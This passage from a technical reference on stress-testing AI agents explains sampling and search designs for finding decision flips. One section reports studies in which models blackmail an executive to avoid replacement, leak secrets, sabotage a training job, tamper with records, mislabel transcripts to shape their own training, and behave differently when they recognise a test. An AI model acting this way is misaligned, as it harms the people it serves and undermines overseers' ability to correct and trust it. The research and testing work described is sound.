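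However, the volume that a design misses doesn't measure the flips that it misses. Any finite set of points has zero volume, even one spread evenly over the whole cube. A design's usefulness depends on how much the tested points reveal about the untested ones, and the two depot agents show that the ball is a poor guide to this. In Case A, every flip lies outside the ball, because a flip needs the twelve factors to total more than 6, and inside the ball they total at most √12, or about 3.5. The slopes still predict those flips correctly. In Case B, some flips lie inside the ball, such as the point with x1 = −0.55, x5 = 0.55, x6 = 0.55 and the other factors at 0, but the one-at-a-time design still misses them.

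The difference is that Case A has an *additive* margin, in which each factor contributes the same amount whatever the others are doing:

margin = baseline margin + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gd(xd).

Here g1(x1) is the change in the margin when only the first factor moves, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other factors. A one-at-a-time design measures exactly these changes. The tester can pick the worst value of each factor separately and add up the effects to get the lowest margin in the whole space. The usual points are enough if the effects are linear. For curved effects, the tester needs more values of each factor but still no combinations.

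Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models, which are additive models whose contributions are all straight lines, but they object that modellers use it without knowing whether their models are linear. The same worry applies to AI systems. Even the simple planner's margin, from the start of this reference, isn't additive, because the planner multiplies a probability by the weight on a loss. The two small edits each cut its margin of 10 by 6, so adding the effects predicts a margin of −2, but the true figure was −1.4. The prediction still gets the flip right here because the changes are small, but it fails completely in Case B. Tests for such interactions need points at which several factors change together.

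### How often published analyses rely on it

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used global methods, which change factors together or repeat single changes from many starting points. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear. In medicine, 30 papers used one-at-a-time analysis and 26 used global methods, while in engineering 16 used one-at-a-time analysis and 38 used global methods.

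The number of these papers that got something wrong is less certain. Only 7% clearly used a linear model, 61% used a nonlinear one, and the rest left it unclear. The review's abstract gives the share of inadequate analyses as 42%. Its conclusion gives up to 65%, or just over 20% if every unclear model was linear.

The method is popular for several reasons besides poor training in statistics. Its results are easy to interpret, and a 2017 preprint of the review adds that modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to move far from it. Some may also prefer not to see how wide the range of possible outputs is. As recently as 2025, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues) described one-at-a-time methods as arguably the most common choice in battery research, although the standard battery model is highly nonlinear.

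### Repeating the method from random baselines

Testers can improve the method with fairly little computation by changing one factor at a time from many starting points. In a *radial design*, the tester picks a random point in the perturbation space, changes each factor once from that point, and then repeats the process from another random point. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) describes the ordinary one-at-a-time design as a radial design of size one.

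An older version, which M. D. Morris published in 1991, keeps each change instead of undoing it. The tester starts at a random point and changes every factor once, in a series of steps called a trajectory. A trajectory is a kind of chain, but it is used to measure effects, not to reach a flip. With d factors, each trajectory has d + 1 points, so r trajectories take r × (d + 1) points. Ten trajectories with twelve factors take 130 points, while measuring each effect with its own pair of points would take 240. Morris's scheme needs fewer because it uses most points twice, as *Equitable (d,m)-edge designs* (2013) explains.

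Each step gives an *elementary effect*. If f is the output, such as the margin, and a step changes factor i by Δ, then the elementary effect is

EE_i = (f after the step − f before the step) / Δ.

After r trajectories, the tester has r elementary effects for each factor and summarises them with two numbers. The first is the mean absolute effect:

μ*_i = (|EE_i(1)| + |EE_i(2)| + … + |EE_i(r)|) / r.

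The absolute values matter because a factor that raises the margin in some places and lowers it in others could otherwise have an average effect near zero, as *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) notes. The second number is the spread, or standard deviation, of the effects:

σ_i = √( [(EE_i(1) − μ_i)² + … + (EE_i(r) − μ_i)²] / r ),

where μ_i is the ordinary mean, with signs kept.

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) sorts factors into three groups by their μ* and σ. A factor with a small μ* has little effect. A large μ* with a small σ indicates a steady, linear effect, and a large σ indicates that the effect curves or depends on other factors. Under a rule of thumb from *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025), the effect is almost linear if the ratio σ/μ* is at most 0.1, and there are strong nonlinearities or interactions if it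 is 1 or more. The ratio doesn't distinguish nonlinearities from interactions or identify the other factors involved.

Researchers still use Morris's method for complex simulations. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies it to a simulator of human physiology, using 20 trajectories through seven inputs, which takes 160 runs for each condition. Each step covers two-thirds of an input's range. The analysis drops an elementary effect if either of its two runs has a warning flag. A tester could apply the same rule to AI runs that end without a decision.

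At the depot, every elementary effect in Case A is −0.5, so each factor has a μ* of 0.5 and a σ of zero. The effects therefore seem to be additive, which the tester could not have learned from the original 25 points.

Case B is harder. Suppose the output is 1 for hold and 0 for send, and each factor has four equally spaced levels, with steps of two-thirds of the range as in the physiology study. A step in x5 changes the decision only if it crosses 0.5 while x6 is at its highest level and x1 is at its lowest. Half of the steps cross 0.5, and x6 and x1 are each at the required level a quarter of the time, so one step in 32 changes the decision. Over many trajectories, σ/μ* approaches about 5.6, which correctly indicates an interaction. But with 20 trajectories, there is a 53% chance that x5 never changes the decision and the tester would dismiss it as irrelevant. Reducing that chance below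 5% takes 95 trajectories, or 1,235 points.

Repeating the full low-and-high design from random starting points also finds some of the flips directly. In Case B, a repetition succeeds if at least two of the three conditions hold at its starting point, because moving the remaining factor to its limit then completes the combination. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so the chance of success is 10 in 64, or about 16%. Ten repetitions take 250 points and have an 82% chance of finding a flip. Repeating the design from the original baseline would never find one.

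So the repeated version is a sound screening tool, as long as the tester doesn't discard a factor after only a few trajectories. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* found that radial designs work better than Morris's trajectories for estimating elementary effects. The tester can also start with a small radial design and add points later to measure how much of the output's variation involves each factor.

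### Removing one motive from an AI agent

AI researchers often remove one suspected cause of a model's misbehaviour to see whether the behaviour stops. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* did this with 16 models. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and learned that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. The main version gave the model two motives for blackmail. The company was going to replace it that day, and its instructed goal of serving American interests conflicted with the company's new strategy.

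The researchers then removed the goal conflict and kept the threat of replacement. To test a goal conflict without a threat, they used a different scenario, in which the model could leak confidential defence blueprints to a rival company. The table gives the rates for six of the models, from 100 samples each.

| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
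|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in a single sample from Llama 4 Maverick. Either motive alone was therefore enough to cause harmful behaviour in some models.

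With both motives, 12 of the 16 models chose blackmail in more than half of the samples. Removing the goal conflict from that baseline flipped the majority decision in six of them and left it unchanged in the other six, though two of these results are too close to one half to be certain. The starting point matters here too. A tester who began with neither motive and added only the threat would have found the flip in Claude Opus 4 but not in GPT-4.1, which needed more than the threat. To learn whether GPT-4.1 would choose blackmail with the goal conflict alone or only with both motives, a tester would have to try the conflict without the threat in the blackmail scenario. The leak results can't be used to answer this because they concern a different action.

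The labels also make the causes seem more distinct than they are. To remove the goal conflict, the researchers deleted the model's stated goal, the company's change of strategy, and the difference in goals between the model and its replacement. In this report's terms, that changes a goal factor and at least two world-state factors together. Another of their experiments isolated the goal better by giving Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leak scenario, each in conflict with the company's plans. The leak rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy.

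### What changed in newer models

The original blackmail scenario no longer produces flips in Anthropic's newer models. According to *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has chosen blackmail in this evaluation. Better training is part of the reason, but the models may also recognise the test. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and the company did not trust these tests to show how it would behave in a real situation.

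*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's decision. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. "This is a test" is therefore a world-state factor that a tester may change by accident, since any edit that makes a scenario less realistic can also alter the decision.

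Lynch and colleagues also built new scenarios and found four other kinds of failure: secret sabotage, help with fraud, deliberately wrong labels, and coaching an employee to leak confidential information. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI training job that it objected to. In another scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records of a suspicious payment in all 20 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. The researchers caution against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenarios to draw out failures from particular models.

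Their labelling experiment is a much cleaner example of changing one factor. They asked models to read 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and to label each one compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. One sentence in the prompt said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models *not* to behave this way. In other versions of the prompt, the researchers either removed that sentence or changed it to refer to transcripts labelled compliant. They kept the transcripts and labelling instructions the same.

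Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls with the original sentence, 18.9% without it, and 3.3% with the reversed sentence. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6%, 27.8%, and 16.7%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of calls even with the original sentence, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. Since only the stated consequence changed in the prompt, it must have caused the drop within each Claude model.

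The researchers also kept the original sentence about training but made the labelling instructions stricter, defining any refusal as non-compliant. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of calls it returned no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose one. A tester who counted only wrong labels would have concluded that both models had improved, and missed that Claude Mythos Preview had mostly stopped answering.

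## Building up chains of changes

The tester can build a chain by keeping each change and adding another, instead of restoring each factor before changing the next. The chain ends when it flips the decision or reaches a set length. Chains differ in how the tester picks the next change.

### Greedy chains

At each step, a greedy chain keeps the change that lowers the margin most. In Case A, the tester already knows from the 25 points of the one-at-a-time design that setting any factor to +1 lowers the margin by 0.5, and can use those slopes to decide what to add. The first six changes lower the margin from 3 to 0, which doesn't count as a flip, so the agent still sends the shipment. The seventh takes the margin to −0.5, and the agent holds the shipment. The first step of the chain repeats one of the 25 earlier points, so the chain adds only six new ones and the whole search uses 31 points.

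A more cautious tester could measure every remaining change again at each step. With 12 factors that can each move up or down, that means trying 24 changes from the baseline, then 22, then 20, and so on, for up to 126 points over seven steps. Remeasuring adds no information in Case A, because the slopes never change, but it is useful when they do. A sensible compromise is to measure the slopes again only when the margin falls by less than expected from the earlier measurements.

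In Case B, if the margin stays flat until the last condition is met, all the changes tie and a greedy chain has no basis for choosing between them. If the tester breaks ties at random and never returns to a factor, the chain succeeds only when the first two relevant factors it changes, out of three, both move the right way. The next round of trials then finds the third. The chain succeeds one time in four, and a chain that fails uses 156 points.

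A slope can also lead a chain away from a flip. Suppose that in Case B, as in Case A, raising the weight on money (x1) lowers the margin slightly. A greedy chain would then raise x1 first, even though Case B flips only when x1 is low. After that, any single change would either raise the margin or leave it unchanged. This is a *local trap*, and the chain can escape only by accepting a change that temporarily raises the margin.

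One remedy is to look more than one step ahead. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, tried this on learned policies for problems such as sliding puzzles and driving a truck along a line. An action can have several outcomes (the truck may fail to brake, for instance), and the search picks which one occurs. Each outcome has an estimated distance h from an unsafe situation. The greedy version picks the outcome with the lowest h. Another version picks at random, with probability proportional to e^(−h), so it favours close outcomes but sometimes picks a distant one. When the closest outcomes tie, the search can look two steps ahead, then three, until the tie is broken.

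The researchers ran each version 1,000 times per benchmark and compared it with chains that chose outcomes uniformly at random. Where outcomes varied, the guided versions found many more unsafe runs, except in a block-stacking domain where no version found any. The gain was clearest with unlimited lookahead, which also took by far the most extra time. Picking at random instead of greedily mattered mainly with one-step lookahead.

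### Random chains

Without a margin or a distance estimate, the tester may have to choose changes at random. If a chain has 12 steps and each sets a new factor to +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences of directions.

In Case A, the chain flips the decision if the upward steps ever outnumber the downward ones by seven. Sequences with at most two downward steps finish above that level, and there are 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them. Another 79 sequences reach it but finish below it, since reversing every step after the chain first reaches seven pairs each of these with one of the first 79. The chance of a flip is therefore 158/4,096, or 3.9%.

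The tester could instead spend the 12 runs on 12 independent random corners of the cube, setting all the factors to +1 or −1 afresh each time. Each corner flips the decision with probability 79/4,096, so the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − 79/4,096)^12 = 21%.

In Case B, the random chain succeeds only if x5 and x6 go up and x1 goes down, which has probability 1/8. With twelve independent corners, the probability that at least one has this combination is 1 − (7/8)^12, or about 80%.

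| Search with up to 12 points | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with random directions | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Independent random corners | 21% | 80% |
| Chain that raises every factor | 100% | 0% |

Whether a tester finds the flip depends heavily on which directions they assume are adverse. In the last row, a tester who assumes that +1 is always adverse is certain to find the flip in Case A but can never find it in Case B, because raising x1 rules it out.

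Random chains do badly because each point shares all but one of its settings with the point before it, which makes the points correlated. In Case A, the first six points can't flip the decision, whichever directions are chosen. In Case B, one wrong direction for x1, x5 or x6 also prevents every later point from flipping the decision.

Correlation also distorts the count when a chain succeeds. The last of the three conditions in Case B falls into place at step 9.75 on average, and every point after that is also a flip, since the other nine factors don't matter. A successful chain therefore contains 3.25 flips on average, but they amount to one discovery. If 3 of the 12 points in a chain are flips, the tester can't conclude that a quarter of the perturbation space flips. (Independent sampling does allow that kind of estimate.)

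### How the order of changes matters

A flip can depend on several changes in the chain, not just the last one. In Case A, all seven changes contribute equally, and which one comes seventh depends only on the tester's chosen order. In Case B, a chain may contain nine or ten changes by the time the decision flips, of which only three matter. The tester can find the necessary changes by undoing each change in turn and putting it back only if the decision reverts. This takes at most one more point per change.

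The order of the changes can also affect the decision. If the tester makes all the changes within one conversation, the earlier versions of the facts are still in the language model's context when it decides. Two chains that end with the same goals and facts may then produce different decisions. Unless the tester wants to study the effect of order, they should test each point in a fresh run that states only the current version.

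### Tree search

A single chain commits to each change it makes. Tree search keeps many partial chains and can go back to any of them. The usual version, *Monte Carlo tree search*, repeats four operations:

1. Starting from the baseline, follow the tree of chains built so far, choosing a branch at each fork.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add one new change.
3. Continue from there with random changes up to a set length.
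4. Score the result, and use the score to update the average of every branch on the route.

At each fork, tree search favours branches with good average scores but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, a rule from the theory of bandit problems. In the Case B trap described above, a greedy chain raises the weight on money and gets stuck. A tree search would also try that branch often at first, but as the branch's bonus shrank, the search would go back and try lowering the weight. However, if every point scores the same until a flip appears, the averages are all equal and the search is close to random until it finds its first flip.

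Engineers first used this search for stress tests in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In a simulator, the search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It received a reward if the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Otherwise it received a penalty equal to their closest distance, so closer passes scored better. A further term favoured probable manoeuvres, because almost any system fails if the other pilot does something extreme enough.

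The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In encounters with three aircraft, the search found a case in which all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way, a rare fault that the developers already knew about and were working on. Lee and colleagues could not say whether near-collisions were impossible in the encounters where the search found none, or whether the search had missed them.

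Researchers then applied the method to self-driving cars. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with the search controlling the pedestrian. Earlier versions needed a new search for every starting position, such as a car 30 or 40 metres away. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the tree with a neural network that learns to choose disturbances from any starting position in a range. Tree search is still used, for example in *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for questions that language models get wrong. It returns both to questions whose variations tend to cause failures and to questions it has explored little.

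### Nine changes to a driving prompt

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, a study they revised in January 2026, applied adaptive stress testing to language models that make driving decisions. The model reads a description of a highway scene and chooses to accelerate, slow down, carry on, or move left or right. The search can make nine changes to the prompt:

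- give the model a conservative driving style, or an aggressive one (two changes)
- remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details of the vehicles (four changes)
- remove the worked examples of past decisions
- add noise to the measurements
- shuffle the order of the details

The driving style is a goal factor because the aggressive version tells the model to try to drive fast when it is safe. Missing and noisy measurements are world-state factors, while shuffling is closer to a neutral rewording.

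The search must choose one style and leave at least one type of measurement in place. With 2 styles, 15 combinations of measurements and 8 combinations of the other three changes, there are 240 possible settings. The same changes can be made in many orders, so there are far more chains than settings (17,320, according to an appendix). In the aircraft simulator, events happened one after another, so their order mattered. Here the scene is frozen, and different branches of the tree often lead to the same prompt. The researchers therefore stored the model's answers for each setting and reused them.

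At each new setting, the model made five decisions, which the search scored for "undesirability" in one of three ways. The first, *normalised Shannon entropy*, is a standard measure of how evenly the answers are spread. The second, *action diversity*, multiplies together 1 − C/5 for every action, where C is the number of runs that chose it, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Five identical answers score 0, a three–two split scores 0.73, and five different answers score 1. The third is the average reward that the simulator gives for the chosen actions, with its sign reversed so that slow driving and crashes score highly. The search's reward for each change is the rise in the undesirability score. Over a whole chain these rises add up to the score of the final setting, so a change that lowers the score can still be part of a chain with a high total reward.

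The first two scores are high when the model is undecided, which usually means that its margin is near zero. They are zero when the model firmly decides to do the opposite of its baseline decision, even though that is a flip. In one scene with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, all five runs accelerated under one setting with the aggressive style, and all five slowed down under another with the conservative style. At least one of those decisions must differ from the baseline, yet both settings have a diversity of zero. A tester who wants to find flips should use a score that compares each decision with the baseline.

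In the same scene, diversity fell and then rose along a single chain of changes. With the conservative style and no worked examples, the five answers split two–two–one, a diversity of 0.87. Shuffling the details made the answers unanimous. Also removing the lane details raised the diversity to 0.94, with four different actions in five runs. A greedy search would have rejected the shuffle because it lowered diversity. Some of this variation is probably luck, because each score comes from five runs and the study lists these steps as the most extreme in the tree.

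### Did the tree search concentrate on unstable settings?

The researchers built trees for 20 scenes with each of three small open models. A full tree covered nearly all 240 settings. Two kinds of partial tree covered about 60 settings, or 25%. "Deep" trees allowed chains of up to seven changes, and "shallow" trees allowed up to five. For searches guided by action diversity, the table shows the share of visited settings in which the five runs produced at least three different actions.

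| Tree | Llama 3.2 3B | Dolphin 3.0 8B | Qwen 3 8B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 52% | 24% | 45% |
| Partial, deep | 63% | 51% | 20% | 45% |
| Partial, shallow | 61% | 49% | 20% | 43% |

With entropy as the score, the overall shares were 46%, 45% and 47%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial trees are an efficient way to search and can reveal as much about a model as full trees.

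The figures support a weaker conclusion, that a partial tree gives a fair picture of the whole, as would a random quarter of the settings. A full tree visits almost every setting, so its 45% is how common unstable settings are overall. Sixty settings drawn at random would contain about 27 unstable ones on average, and the partial trees found 26. If the search had learned where the model was unstable and concentrated there, the partial trees would have a clearly higher share of unstable settings than the full ones.

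Qwen is the most informative case because the search had so much room to improve. Its full trees contained 56 unstable settings on average, almost enough to fill a partial tree. The partial trees guided by diversity found 12, fewer than the 14 or so that a random draw would have found. With entropy as the score, the shallow trees did slightly better than the full ones (27% against 24%) and the deep trees did worse (18%). These differences are small compared with the variation between scenes.

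Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the tree search with a random search. This comparison would take almost no work, since the stored answers from the full trees already cover nearly every setting and anyone with the data could draw 60 of them at random. It should also include how soon each method finds the single most unstable setting, because a search can find that setting early without raising the overall share.

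Several things may explain the lack of concentration. The partial trees ran for only 64 or 100 rounds, so the averages had little time to settle, and scores from five runs are noisy. The space is also small enough that a clever search is unnecessary. Testing every setting takes 1,200 runs per scene, and the researchers estimated that 20 scenes would cost $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

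The one advantage of full trees was that they found more settings in which the model firmly chose different actions, which is closer to a flip as defined in this report. For Llama, the reward-based score also tended to find more of these firm choices than the two scores based on disagreement.

### Lowering the threshold in stages

Some flips are so rare that thousands of random points would miss them. *Subset simulation* uses many short chains to reach such flips and to estimate how rare they are. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001 for structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called multilevel splitting. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the procedure, which looks like this for a search for flips:

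1. Draw 1,000 random points and measure the margin at each.
2. Keep the 100 points with the lowest margins, and set a threshold halfway between the 100th and the 101st.
3. Start a chain from each of those 100 points and extend it by nine more. Each new point is a random variation on the last. If its margin is above the threshold, the chain stays where it was and counts the old point again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000 points until at least 100 of them are flips.

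Each stage keeps a tenth of the points, so after L thresholds the estimated probability of a flip is 0.1^L times the share of flips in the last set. The share kept can vary, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3.

In Case A, the first threshold would be a margin of about 1.7 and the second about 0.7. About a tenth of the third set would then be flips, so the estimated share of flips would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, close to the true value of 0.00101. The search uses 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 points. The greedy chain found a flip with only 31 points, but it didn't estimate how common flips were. Ordinary random sampling with 2,800 points would find about three flips.

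The savings grow as flips become rarer. Zuev's first example has two random inputs that follow a standard normal distribution. A failure occurs if their sum exceeds 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Subset simulation used 9,100 points and estimated 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, while ordinary sampling would need about 10 billion points to expect a single failure. The method also worked with 1,000 inputs, as long as their sum decided the outcome, which makes that example similar to Case A but larger.

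Small steps in these chains produce points that are nearly copies of each other, while large steps usually land above the threshold, so the chain keeps repeating its old point. Either way, the 1,000 points are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Zuev reports a rule of thumb, which is to choose a step size at which the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of its moves.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Answer length serves the same purpose here as a margin does for a flip between two choices. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated the probability at 0.000335. Ordinary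 sampling with that many prompts would find about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated probability was 0.0131.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals in all four. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. The probabilities depend heavily on how the method generates prompts. It builds them from tokens it picks with a second, smaller model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The probability of a flip likewise depends on the tester's ranges and sampling rule.

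A related method works on a model's answers instead of its prompts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and use more of the remaining runs to continue the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare failure. This could help when a decision flips in only one of many thousands of runs at the same point. The method needs access to the model's internal signals, which most commercial models don't provide.

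Subset simulation has three weaknesses in a search for flips. The first is cost. *Bayesian subset simulation* warns that the ordinary version isn't practical when each evaluation is expensive, and a long agent task with several runs per point certainly is. (Its own version is designed to need fewer evaluations.)

Tied scores are the second problem. In Case B, the first 1,000 random points would include about 16 flips, and if the margin is flat, the other 984 would all tie. The tester would then have no way to choose the best 100. Eshra and colleagues also note that ties can bias the estimated probabilities. If margins are noisy, some points will be selected by luck, so the selected points need fresh runs before the tester starts chains from them.

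The third weakness is again the local trap. Suppose an agent has two flip regions. The margin falls gradually on the way to the first, as in Case A, but drops suddenly at the second, which is much rarer, as in Case B. The points with the lowest margins all lie on the way to the first region, so the chains start there and stay there. The search then returns many flips and a precise-looking probability, but misses the second region.

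## Sampling the whole space evenly

In a space-filling design, the tester fixes the points in advance and spreads them over the whole perturbation space, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. The tester doesn't need a margin or a guess about which direction is adverse, and can run all the points at once. But the design doesn't use earlier results to choose later points, so most points may fall far from any flip.

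Sample points can be evenly spread on average over the whole space, along each factor, across small groups of factors, or in their distances from one another. Common designs differ in which of these they guarantee.

### Independent random points

The simplest method draws every factor's value at random, separately for each point. For the depot, a computer picks a number u between 0 and 1 for each of the twelve factors and converts it to 2u − 1. The chance that a point lands in any part of the space then equals that part's share of the volume.

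Random sampling is even on average, but any one sample has clumps and gaps. Puy, Roy and Saltelli (2022), in *Discrepancy measures for sensitivity analysis*, divided a square into 64 equal cells and placed 64 random points in it. The points landed in only 40 of the cells.

### Latin hypercube samples

A Latin hypercube sample spreads its points evenly along each factor. To make one with N points, the tester divides each factor's range into N equal intervals and shuffles their order separately for each factor. The first point takes the first interval in every factor's shuffled list, the second point takes the second, and so on. Within its interval, each value is random. If k is the interval's number and u is a random number between 0 and 1, the value on the depot's scale is

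−1 + 2 × (k − 1 + u) / N.

With four points, the intervals run from −1 to −0.5, −0.5 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Suppose the shuffled orders are 3, 1, 4, 2 for the weight on money (x1), 2, 4, 1, 3 for the signs of damage (x5) and 1, 3, 4, 2 for the laboratory (x6). At the first point, x1 has k = 3, and if u is 0.4 its value is −1 + 2 × 2.4/4 = 0.2. Filling in the rest the same way might give:

| Point | x1 (interval) | x5 (interval) | x6 (interval) |
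|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (3) | −0.2 (2) | −0.9 (1) |
| 2 | −0.7 (1) | 0.7 (4) | 0.1 (3) |
| 3 | 0.9 (4) | −0.6 (1) | 0.8 (4) |
| 4 | −0.4 (2) | 0.4 (3) | −0.3 (2) |

The other nine factors get columns of their own.

Each column has exactly one value in each quarter of the range, but the sample doesn't guarantee even coverage of combinations of values. Point 2 meets two of the three conditions for a flip in Case B, since the weight on money is low and the signs of damage are strong, but the laboratory isn't available enough, so the agent still sends the shipment. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, warn that when two factors are plotted against each other, the points can even fall roughly along a diagonal, leaving much of the square empty. One remedy is to build the sample on a grid. They give an example with nine points and four factors, where plotting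 any two factors puts one point in each cell of a three-by-three grid.

Latin hypercube samples are also hard to extend. The intervals depend on N, so adding one point means drawing a new sample and running all of it again (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015, *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*).

### Sobol' sequences

A Sobol' sequence is a fixed list in which new points tend to fill the gaps between earlier ones. For the first factor, the computer writes the point's number in binary and reverses the digits after a binary point. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 11 in binary, so they become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, or 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. The other factors use the same digits but combine them with their own tables of fractions, which stops the factors from moving in step. With two factors, and counting from zero, the first four points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), one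 in each quarter of the square. (Software often adds a random shift, because the first point would otherwise always be a corner.)

Here "evenly" refers to blocks of the space. If the tester cuts every factor's range in half, n factors give 2^n blocks, and the sequences that Kucherenko and colleagues used put exactly one of the first 2^n points in each. In the test with 64 cells, Puy and colleagues found that 64 Sobol' points reached 59 of them. Each added factor doubles the number of points needed for the guarantee, so the depot's twelve factors need 4,096.

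A stronger property is that when the range of each of n factors is divided into quarters, each of the resulting 4^n blocks contains one of 4^n points. For three factors, that takes 64 points. Case B's flip region is exactly one such block in x1, x5 and x6, so a 64-point sequence with this property for those three factors would always hit it, while 64 independent points would have a 63.5% chance. But the property doesn't hold for every group of three among the twelve factors, and the tester doesn't know beforehand which three matter.

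### Maximin designs

A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. A computer usually starts from a random arrangement, moves points and keeps the changes that increase this distance.

This tends to push points towards the edges. With two factors and four points, the best arrangement is the four corners of the square, where each factor takes only two values. The effect is also strong in the depot's twelve-dimensional box, where two random corners are typically about √24 = 4.9 apart, while two random points inside it are about √8 = 2.8 apart. A common compromise is to search only Latin hypercube samples for the largest spacing, for instance by swapping two values within a column. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) notes that most studies use heuristic versions, which may not have the largest possible spacing.

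Points can be far apart and cover each factor evenly, yet still cover combinations of two or three factors poorly. A criterion called maximum projection tries to prevent this by multiplying the distances between two points along each factor, so a pair that is close on any factor scores badly. But when Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 designs this way, the points systematically avoided the corners. At the depot, such a design would miss flips in Case A, which all lie towards one corner. The paper's correction measures distance as though the two ends of each range were joined, so the edges are treated like the rest of the range.

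Vořechovský and Mašek also distinguish a set of points that looks even from a sampling method that is even, meaning that over many repetitions it visits every region in proportion to its volume. A tester needs an even method to calculate the chance of finding a flip.

### Why even spacing helps averages more than searches

Latin hypercube sampling became popular largely because it can estimate an average with fewer runs. Lin and Tang give a theorem, published by Stein in 1987, that shows when it does. For N points, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

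(1/N) × (total variance − variance due to main effects).

A factor's *main effect* is how the average output changes with that factor alone. With N independent random points, the variance of the estimated average is the total variance divided by N, so the reduction in variance from even sampling comes entirely from the main effects.

In Case A, the margin is additive, so main effects account for all of its variance. The standard error of the estimated average margin is 0.2 with 25 independent points and 0.008 with a 25-point Latin hypercube. With the hypercube, the tester learns that the average margin is very close to 3, but this average doesn't show whether the margin ever falls below zero.

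A search for flips has an output of 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. This output is far from additive, even if the margin is additive. In Case B, main effects account for one seventh of the output's variance, because the three conditions matter mostly in combination. In Case A, they account for only about 1%. *The Last Expectation* (2026) likewise notes that the method is most effective when the separate effects of single factors dominate.

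In Case B, exactly one point in a four-point Latin hypercube has x5 above 0.5. That point has a one-in-four chance of having x6 above 0.5 and a one-in-four chance of having x1 below −0.5, so the chance that the sample contains a flip is 6.25%, compared with 6.1% for four independent points. With 24 points, the chance is 33.3% for a Latin hypercube and 31.5% for independent points.

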